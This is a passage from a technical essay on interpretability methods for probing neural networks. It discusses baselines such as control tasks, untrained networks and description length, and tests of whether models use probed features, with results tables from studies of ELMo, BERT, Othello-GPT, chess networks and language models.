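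In the test with molecules, Garg again used a series of baselines. The simplest contained only the number of atoms of each element and the total charge. Richer ones added the molecule's rough shape, then its dipole (how unevenly its charge is spread), then three other physical properties. For one energy level the share fell from 71% with the simplest baseline to 69% with the richest, and for the other from 86% to 82%. The conclusion hardly depends on the baseline here, unlike with the linear black/white probe in Othello.

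## Untrained networks and random labels as baselines

The baselines so far depend on a list of facts that the researcher considers simple. Two other baselines do not need such a list. Training the same probe on random labels measures how much the probe can learn by itself. Training it on a network with random weights, as in the chess and Othello studies, measures how much of the score comes from the network's training.

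### Random labels for every word

A part-of-speech probe can succeed by identifying a word from its vector and storing that word's usual tag, even if the vector contains nothing else about grammar. Hewitt and Liang measure this ability with a control task:

1. For each distinct word in the text, draw one of the 45 tags at random.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever its role in the sentence.
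3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with the new labels.
4. Subtract the scores: selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In a random-label baseline, each word is given a random tag that it keeps everywhere. "Cat" might always be tagged as an adverb, for example. The network can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. It can do no better than chance on words that aren't in its training data.

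These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

ELMo's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the probe with 1,000 hidden units has over a million. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12 points on the control task, so the extra units mainly help with the control task. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random activations during training, lowered the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

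The larger probes also often mistakenly tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, which linear probes did less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe with a hidden layer can combine separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name into a distinction the representation doesn't make.

Their second task is to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. Its control task gives each distinct word one of three fixed rules, which attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer was 92.3% accurate on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The negative selectivity doesn't make the 92.3% worthless, because choosing among three rules may be easier than finding the right word in a long sentence. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on one task than for comparing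 tasks.

High selectivity doesn't rule out surface cues either, since a tense probe that predicts the most common tense among the verbs could do badly on random labels and well on real ones.

### When most labels are the same

Class imbalance distorts selectivity. Suppose 95% of the real labels are "no". If the control task keeps those proportions, always answering "no" scores about 95% on it too, so selectivity can't exceed about five points, even for a perfect probe. If the control task instead uses equal numbers of "yes" and "no", a probe that always answers "no" scores 95% on the real task and 50% on the control. Its selectivity is 45 points, although it has learned only which label is more common.

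Now take a probe that is perfect on the real task. On the control task it memorises the labels of 60% of the words in the text and guesses the rest:

| Control labels | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 95% "no" | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 98% | 2 points |
| 50% "no" | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% | 20 points |

The probe memorises equally well in both rows. One solution is to score each task by the share of headroom the probe gains above that task's own majority baseline. The control score is then (98 − 95) / (100 − 95) = 60% in the first row and (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 60% in the second. The score on the real task is 100% in both rows, so the difference is 40 points in each.

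Hewitt and Liang drew their random tags in proportion to the real ones, but say the exact distribution "isn't crucial". That is reasonable for 45 tags with no dominant one, but not for a rare feature. Even labels drawn in the right proportions may not appear in those proportions in the text, because a few words make up much of any text. If a word that makes up 5% of the text happens to get a label meant for 5% of cases, that label becomes about twice as common as intended.

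### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that random labels and random weights can give opposite verdicts on the same probe. Their probe has no separate classifier. It adds a trained sequence of 200 vectors to the start of the input, and GPT-2, a small language model, then outputs the tag itself. They compared it with two ordinary probes on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. The scores are accuracies in percent:

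| Probe | Trained, real tags | Trained, control | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| With hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Always the most common tag | 12.6 | 6.6 | 12.6 | 6.6 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three probes on the trained network, at 19.8 points, which suggests that it memorises the most. But it barely beats a constant guess on the untrained network, so it seems to learn the least by itself.

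Li and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that control accuracy measures only the probe. If that were true, control accuracy would be the same for every representation, but it fell sharply for all three probes when the weights were randomized.

The objection is sound, and it fits Hewitt and Liang's own account. To recall a word's random tag, a probe must first identify the word, which is easier with some representations than others. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. Hewitt and Liang used this to compare ELMo's layers. Linear probes on the second layer were slightly less accurate than those on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0), perhaps because the second layer makes words harder to identify.

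Short probe training may partly explain the size of the drop in GPT-2. Li and colleagues trained each probe for a single pass through the data, and in other studies probes on untrained networks have reached tagging accuracies above 90%.

Their table also shows an example of the imbalance problem. The random tags didn't keep the proportions of the real tags, so always guessing the most common tag gives a selectivity of 6.0 points. On the untrained network, prompting has a selectivity of 5.5 points, compared with 2.2 and 3.1 for the other probes, although it has learned little more than which tag is most common.

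### Counting bits instead of errors

Two probes can reach similar accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include that effort in the score. They imagine that Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a better probe shortens the message. But Bob also needs the probe, so the total includes the bits needed to describe it.

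The variational code counts the cost of sending the probe's weights:

code length = cost of the weights − Σ log₂ P(correct label)

Weights that can vary without harming the predictions need little precision, so they take few bits to encode. Training minimises the whole sum, which also removes unnecessary units from the probe.

In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model. Alice and the receiver then train the same probe on those labels, Alice uses it to encode the next batch, and both retrain on everything sent so far. They repeat this until all the labels have been sent. Because both sides train the probe themselves, Alice never sends its weights. If the probe learns from few examples, the later batches take fewer bits to encode, so the total code is short.

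Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the variational code in thousands of bits (kbits):

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Code, real tags | Code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors, no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

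Encoding the 950,000 labels without any model would take about 5,100 kbits. At layer 1, the two accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits as the real ones. The online code gives a similar result, with 96 kbits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Training for the variational code also cut the two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

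Code length was also more stable than accuracy. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy changed with the random seed, but layer 1 always had the shorter code.

At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones. We should expect this, because a word has the same vector in every sentence at that layer, which is enough to determine its random tag but not always its real one. Voita and Titov say that accuracy is wrong here, but it correctly shows which labels the probe can predict better. Code length instead measures which labels are easier to learn.

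Code length also handles imbalance better than accuracy does. If 95% of labels are "no", knowing the class sizes reduces the code length from 1 bit per label to 0.29. The code length for the real labels can still fall from there towards zero, while the code length for random labels stays near 0.29, so the five-point limit on accuracy differences has no equivalent here. However, the baseline for the comparison should be 0.29. Voita and Titov report compression relative to a code that treats all labels as equally likely, and on such data the class sizes alone would produce a compression of 3.5.

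Random tags take more bits to encode at each higher layer, presumably because words become harder to identify. So code length, like selectivity, doesn't separate the probe's contribution from the representation's.

### What random weights pass on

Random weights scramble the input without necessarily losing it. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a random square matrix W. Such a matrix almost always has an inverse, and a linear probe with weights v on the layer's output computes

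v · (Wx) = (Wᵀv) · x

so it can do exactly what a linear probe on x can do.

Nonlinear layers can make more features readable by a linear probe. For example, a linear probe can't detect whether two activations have opposite signs from the activations themselves, but it often can from the output of a wide random layer that sets negative values to zero. The random layer then acts as an untrained hidden layer of the probe.

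Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state the general result. Under certain conditions, a linear probe can predict k quantities from d random features with a total squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

where K limits the size of each feature's output and R measures how complicated the quantities are as functions of the input. Given enough random features, good linear prediction is guaranteed without any learning in the network. In their simulation with two hidden quantities, about 100 random features brought R² close to 1.

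In networks that read text word by word, context survives too. Ignoring the nonlinear steps, the state at word t is

hₜ = Bxₜ + ABxₜ₋₁ + A²Bxₜ₋₂ + …

where A and B are random matrices and x is a word's vector. Each earlier word passes through a different random matrix, so a probe can partly tell the words and their positions apart.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested how much a probe can gain from this. They probed trained and untrained networks of this kind for parts of speech and for supertags, a set of 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table compares the best trained language model, the untrained network and a per-word frequency baseline, using the better of each network's two layers. The scores are accuracies in percent:

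| Task | Share of probe training data | Trained | Untrained | Frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100% | 96.9 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 96.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 93.1 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62.3 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained network is only 3 points behind the trained one on parts of speech and 8 on supertags. With 1% of the data, it falls below the frequency baseline. Zhang and Bowman attribute this to the probe identifying the neighbouring words and memorising which tags go with which combinations, which takes many examples.

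To check this, they trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of positions away from among about 1,000 candidates. Probes on every trained network did worse than probes on the untrained one. The trained networks' better tagging therefore can't come just from making neighbouring words easier to identify.

The apparent benefit of training the network depends on how much data the probe gets. For parts of speech, probe accuracy is 3 points higher on the trained network than on the untrained one when the probe gets all the data, and 20 points higher when it gets 1%.

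Description length also leaves the size of training's benefit uncertain, because the estimate depends on which code is used. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights above them. On the task of labeling phrases by type, the trained first layer shortened the variational code from 1,181 kbits to 603, and the random layer shortened it to 877, about half the saving. By the online code, the random layer achieved only 12% of the trained layer's saving, even though the two codes agree well on trained representations.

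### Molecules and brain scans

Untrained networks can match trained ones almost exactly when the label is easy to compute from the input. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by choosing a series of chemical reactions. Its training rewarded drug-likeness, a standard score that combines properties such as size and polarity. They trained linear probes for eleven properties on the network's vectors for 32,054 molecules.

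Probes predicted a molecule's size with an R² of 0.996 and whether it contains a halogen with an AUROC of 1.000. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance, so there was no sign of a fault in the procedure.

Probes did about as well on the untrained network as on the trained one. For drug-likeness, R² was 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. The largest gain from training for any property was 0.036, and probes for size did slightly better on the untrained network. Only the trained network produces molecules with high rewards, so training clearly changed it, but these probes couldn't detect the change.

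Shuffling the labels did not reveal the problem because it removes every link between molecule and label, so a probe can do no better than chance on new molecules, whatever the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang's random tags are more demanding because a word keeps its tag when it recurs, so memorising tags can help a probe on new sentences. A dataset of distinct molecules has no obvious equivalent to these recurring words.

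A baseline of standard chemical descriptors was also harder to interpret than the untrained network. The descriptors scored 0.612 for drug-likeness, above the trained network. When A S and colleagues split the data so that training and test molecules had different core structures, the descriptors fell to 0.568 and the trained network beat them by 0.019, which could have been mistaken for evidence that it had learned chemistry. They didn't repeat the untrained comparison on this harder split. They also used only one set of random weights, but another set would be unlikely to turn the trained network's gain of 0.005 over the untrained one into a large gain.

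In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) adds the raw input as a further baseline. The study probed three copies of a network for 3-D scans, one trained on about 41,000 brain scans, one trained on CT scans and one untrained. The probes predicted which of six research sites had made a scan. Scores run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect:

| Input to the probe | Site score |
|---|---|
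| Network trained on brain scans | 0.948 |
| Network trained on CT scans | 0.926 |
| Untrained network | 0.956 |
| Scan shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, no network | 0.95 |

The last row comes from a smaller group of people and a single data split, so small differences from the other rows mean little. But the site can be predicted from a very coarse copy of the scan, and neither training nor the architecture is needed to explain the score. Statistically removing age, sex and diagnosis from the network's output left at least 95% of the site score, so differences in those attributes between the sites' volunteers explain little of it.

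Rahbar also tested whether training improved predictions of age, sex and autism diagnosis. On one random split of the data, a trained network led the untrained one by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons. The largest lead was for diagnosis (0.241 against 0.084), but it shrank to 0.023 when averaged over 50 splits. After averaging, only one of the 30 comparisons still showed a lead of 0.05, and its intervals overlapped. All the networks predicted these attributes poorly, so the study may have been unable to detect a modest benefit.

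### How the probe's settings change the untrained score

Using the same probe on both networks doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Kutluozen and colleagues studied DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, on drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Their linear probes predicted 12 coordinates that fix where the figures stand. They used ridge regression, which chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

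Σ (y − w · h − b)² + α‖w‖²

where the last term penalises large weights.

With the probe's regularization penalty α fixed at 1, the average R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for the untrained one. Choosing α separately for each network, by testing several values on held-out parts of the training data, raised the scores to 0.91 and 0.66. This reduced the apparent benefit of training from 0.55 to 0.25.

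The cause is the scale of the activations. If one network's activations are c times smaller, a probe needs weights c times larger to make the same predictions, which makes the penalty c² times larger. The untrained networks' activations had 14 to 29 times less variance, so the penalty for the same predictions was roughly 14 to 29 times larger. Researchers should therefore tune the penalty strength separately for each network, or at least put the activations on the same scale.

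Even the fairer comparison can mislead, because an untrained network can be a weaker baseline than the input itself. Beating it doesn't show that the trained network computed anything new. A linear probe on the raw images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, had an R² of 0.995, higher than the probe on either network. The pixel probe had four times as many inputs, but the result suggests that training helped the network keep information about position that random weights partly lose, and that it didn't make position easier to read than it was in the image.

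Kutluozen and colleagues also propose reversing the probe, to predict the activations from the feature:

reverse R² = 1 − (variance in the activations that the features leave unexplained) / (total variance in the activations)

A probe can recover a feature perfectly even when that feature accounts for very little of what the activations contain. In one simulation, wide trained and untrained networks both had an ordinary R² of 1.000. The reverse R² was 0.99 for a network trained with a strong penalty on its weights, but only about 0.2 for the untrained one. For DINOv3 on the drawn scenes, the reverse R² was 0.18 with training and 0.02 without.

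The reverse score also needs baselines. On simple pictures of a single shape, it was 0.61 for the untrained DINOv3 and 0.09 for the trained one. Position and size explain much of the variation between such pictures, so a random network whose representation stays close to its input scores well without having learned anything.

### A test against many untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for testing thousands of places at once.

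The paper asks researchers to state what exactly they are claiming and for which inputs, to report the uncertainty, and to name the alternatives that their evidence rules out. For probes, it proposes a test against many untrained networks. The researcher re-initialises the network B times, probes each copy in the same way and computes

p = (1 + number of untrained copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

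With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just enough for the usual 5% threshold.

The paper ran this test with 100 untrained copies of BERT. Probes for whether a film review is positive beat random guessing at every layer of the trained network, but they didn't significantly beat probes on the untrained copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers. The result for reviews doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment, because the probes had only 1,000 sentences and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. Conversely, a gain with a small p-value can still be too small to matter.

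The researcher also has to decide what to randomise. Re-initialising the whole network tests for any effect of training, including the training of the word vectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested what the later layers contribute in Pythia-160m, a small language model, by keeping the trained word vectors and randomising only the layers above them. When probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names, R² was about 0.45 on the word vectors and fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. It was significantly higher on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones. But a layer could beat 0.38 just by passing on the word vectors unchanged, so 0.45 should be the baseline for any claim that the later layers add to what the model encodes about geography.

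## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even if a probe beats every baseline, the network may not use what the probe reads. Suppose a trained network computes whether the subject of the main verb is singular or plural, but its output layer gives this feature a weight of zero. A probe could read the feature perfectly, and the same probe on an untrained network might do no better than chance. Yet changing the feature in the activations would never change the output.

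Real networks also seem to carry features they don't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares models trained on a task that required a property, such as tense or subject number, with models trained on a task that didn't. Probes for the property scored about the same on both.

Researchers have two main tests of whether a model uses a feature. They can remove the feature from the activations and check whether the model gets worse at its task. They can also edit the feature, for example from singular to plural, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

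### Removing a feature

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from the last layer of BERT. For each property, they

1. trained a linear probe for it on the activations,
2. removed the probe's direction from every vector,
3. trained a new probe on what was left and removed its direction too,
4. repeated this until a new probe scored within one point of the majority baseline,
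5. passed the remaining activations to BERT's output layer and measured how well it predicted words.

If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then step 2 computes

h′ = h − (w · h)w

which makes the probe's weighted sum zero for every input. A probe with several labels has one direction for each, and all of them go.

Deleting directions could harm a model whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and its word accuracy was about 94% before any removal, because in this test the correct word was visible in the input. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

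| Property | Majority baseline | Probe | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
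| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT clearly uses part of speech to predict words, and removing that information did the most damage where one would expect. Elazar and colleagues hid each word so that BERT had to predict it from context. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, and in one sentence BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

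Phrase boundaries don't seem to matter at this layer. The probe for phrase starts closes 63% of the gap between the majority baseline and perfect accuracy, compared with 53% for named entities, yet removing phrase starts didn't lower BERT's accuracy. BERT may use them in earlier layers, since removing them at some middle layers lowered its accuracy slightly when the word was hidden.

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the drop in word accuracy. But the drops include damage that removing random directions would also have caused. Subtracting that damage reduces the loss for grammatical relations from 87 points to 5 and raises the rank correlation across the six properties to about 0.6. Six properties are too few to make either correlation reliable, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence that a feature can be readable but unimportant.

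Removing a property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues restored the removed property as an explicit label and retrained the output layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for the 12 tags and for named entities, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

### Why one direction is rarely enough

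Many studies skip the repetition and remove only the first probe's direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical network that stores a label y twice, so that h = (y, y), and a probe that reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one reads y from the second copy without error. If the network's later layers use the first copy, its performance collapses, and if they use the second, its performance doesn't change. Neither result shows whether the network needs y, because the second copy of y remains.

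Jiang tested this on small networks that track a running quantity, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After Jiang removed one direction, new probes nearly always recovered the original accuracy. On that task and one that involves composing permutations, removing one direction reduced the networks' performance by at most 5%. That result alone would suggest that the networks hardly use the feature. But removing directions repeatedly eliminated 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%.

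### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Editing a representation tests a more specific prediction than removing it does. If Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to find legal moves, changing one disc in that representation should make the model predict the moves that are legal on the changed board.

Li and colleagues tested this with their nonlinear probe. To turn a white disc black, they computed how the probe's loss L for the new board depends on each activation, and shifted the activations at the latest move to reduce it:

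x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where α sets the size of each step. They then ran the next layer, edited its output in the same way, and continued to the last layer. Nanda and colleagues later used a simpler edit. They added a linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer.

Both studies scored the edits by comparing the network's top N predictions with the N moves that are legal on the new board. The number of errors is the number of illegal moves among those predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. For the baseline, they scored the unedited network's predictions against the new board:

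| Change to the board | Type of edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of one disc | Nonlinear | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Colour of one disc, on boards that no legal game can reach | Nonlinear | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Colour of one disc | Linear | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc erased | Linear | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| One of the latest flips undone | Linear | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Because both lists have N moves, every illegal move in the predictions takes the place of a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means about one wrong move in 20 boards.

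This is strong evidence that the network uses the board its probes read. Random damage to the activations would be very unlikely to produce the right legal moves for a different board. The unreachable boards also rule out that the edit merely makes the network recall a similar game from training. The edits work even late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average, although the network often computes the legal moves at that stage before it has computed the whole board.

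The edits don't show whether the network uses local rules, because a neuron that checks three squares would respond to a change in one of them, and so would a more general procedure.

### Complete edits with few side effects

An edit can fail to change the feature fully, or change other features as well. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both faults in BERT's last layer. In "the boy with the keys [...] the door", the verb should agree with "boy" and not with "keys". They changed the number of the subject and used separately trained probes to check two things: whether the subject's number had changed, which they call completeness, and whether the number of the nearby noun had stayed the same. (They call this second property selectivity, but it has nothing to do with control tasks.) A score of 1 is perfect:

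| Method | Completeness | Nearby noun preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear edit (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Gradient edit (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Repeated removal, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 |

At most strengths of the linear edit, BERT chose the wrong verb form almost every time, as expected if it relies on the subject's number. But the edit also disturbed the nearby noun, and that may have caused some of the effect.

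A completeness of 0.33 means that after removal, the checking probes still gave one of the two answers an average probability of about 83%. The removal may still have worked. Canby and colleagues point out that the subject of an English sentence always has a grammatical number, so the probes were never trained on activations like these, and the probabilities they give may be unreliable. Jiang's check avoids this problem by training a new probe on the altered activations.

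### Random directions and placebos

An intervention also needs a random baseline of the same size. When Jiang's networks counted open brackets, repeated removal took out 100 of 128 dimensions, and removing 100 random ones reduced performance by 31% to 64%. The comparison was more useful at 32 directions, where removing the probe's directions reduced the transformer's performance by 83% and removing random ones reduced it by 4%.

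Random directions can be a weak control, though, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, most of them have little to do with anything the network computes. A harder test compares the direction of interest with a placebo direction, which represents some other concept and which the researcher applies at the same strength.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) uses such a placebo on a 270-million-parameter chess network that chooses moves without searching ahead. The study concerns absolute pins, in which a piece can't legally move because that would expose its own king. A linear probe detected pins much better than the raw-board, untrained-network and random-label baselines.

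The researchers took the average difference between activations for positions with and without a pin and used it to edit the activations, which changed the network's estimate of the position's value. By the usual standards, the probe and the edit together would suggest that the network uses a representation of pins to choose its moves.

Two further results weaken that conclusion. The placebo was the direction for a broader concept, a king standing in line with a bishop, rook or queen. It was nearly at right angles to the pin direction, so the two were distinct, yet it had a larger effect at the same strength. The network's recommended move also rarely changed, even when its value estimate did. That could happen if the edit raised or lowered the values of all the moves together.

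The placebo result shows that a change in the value estimate is not specific evidence for pins. It doesn't show that the network ignores pins, because every pin involves such a line and the network may well use both concepts. The effect on the recommended move was small, and that effect is closer to what people usually mean when they say a network "uses" pins in its play.

### Which parts of a truth probe matter

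A probe's direction can combine features that affect the output with others that don't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) distinguished the two in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, when it was told to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. A truth probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features and ranked these in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

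They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers switched between "true" and "false":

| Removed from the activations | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | not given |
| Features chosen by both alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
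| Features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

With 54 features high in both rankings, the share of changed answers rose to 27%. The model kept giving valid answers, so the changes don't reflect a general breakdown.

The truth probe's direction as a whole does affect the answers, despite the paper's title. But the paper finds that the features most closely aligned with the probe are a poor guide to which parts of the direction matter. One reason is that alignment doesn't measure whether a feature is active. A feature can point exactly along the probe's direction but be zero on nearly every input, and removing it does nothing on those inputs.

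The random baseline is weak because most sparse features are inactive on any given text, so removing 16 random ones hardly alters the activations. The features most aligned with the probe are a better comparison. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activations' length, compared with 5.7% for the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. The gap in answers changed narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%.

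Removing the features also did not make the model honest. In a test with 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features push the model towards saying "true" whether or not the statement is true.

### Concepts that matter in play

Chess offers another measure of importance, which is how many games a program loses without a concept. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, retrained the small network that evaluates positions for Stockfish, a leading chess program. Each new version had never seen positions with a certain concept, such as only one player having two bishops. They then played 9,000 games between each version and the regular program:

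| Concept missing from training | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one player has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one player has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one player has two knights | 10.0 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept, which the researchers chose because it should be irrelevant, had no clear effect given the margin of error of three to four points.

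Linear probe accuracy on the regular network correlated with these losses at 0.69. Probe accuracy was therefore some guide to importance, but it was nearly the same for the pair of bishops and the pair of knights, although the bishops mattered about twice as much. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network lowered the correlation to 0.64. Subtracting instead the accuracy on the network that had never seen the concept raised it to 0.83, and to 0.92 with a nonlinear probe.

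With six concepts, an approximate 95% interval for the correlation of 0.69 runs from −0.3 to 0.96, so the ranking of these methods is uncertain. The experiment also measures how much a network gains from training on positions with a concept, whereas a removal or an edit tests whether the finished network uses the activations that the probe reads.

### Why a failed edit proves little

An edit can leave the output unchanged because the network doesn't use the feature, but also because the label is stored twice, as in Jiang's example, or because later layers undo the change. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that adding a probe's direction at one layer of a language model had no effect on its behaviour, because the change faded within a few layers, but that adding it at a range of layers did affect the output. Li and colleagues edited several layers of Othello-GPT because later layers also draw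 on the unedited activations of earlier moves. In one of their examples, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only after they repeated the edit.

A probe's direction may also be the wrong one for editing the model's activations. Suppose one activation equals y plus some noise n, and another equals n alone. The probe can recover y exactly by subtracting the second from the first. But when y changes in a real input, only the first activation changes, whereas an edit along the probe's direction changes both. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) warns that a direction from which a probe can read whether a model's answer will be correct may not be the best one for changing the outcome. If the network stores a concept nonlinearly, there may be no single direction that works. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes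 such concepts, which nonlinear probes can detect but which don't respond to adding a direction.

The layer where a probe is most accurate is often not the best one to edit. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) studied speakers' sex or gender in Whisper, a speech recognition model, and found a correlation of about zero between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit from editing it. The probe did best at layer 9 and the edit at layer 23. For speakers' ages in HuBERT, another speech model, the correlation was 0.64 and the best layers for the probe and the edit were adjacent. In the chess network with the pins, the best layers differed, as in Whisper.

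Several of these explanations could explain why the robot controller from the beginning didn't move to a later stage of its task when Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted its progress signal. A failed edit is more informative if the researcher tries several strengths and layers, then trains new probes on the edited layer and later layers to check that the change took effect and persisted.

One of Jiang's networks gave an almost convincing negative result. With 23 directions removed, a new linear probe distinguished odd from even with only 51.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%, yet the network still solved the task. The network evidently didn't need a linear representation of the answer at that layer, but it could have been using a nonlinear one.
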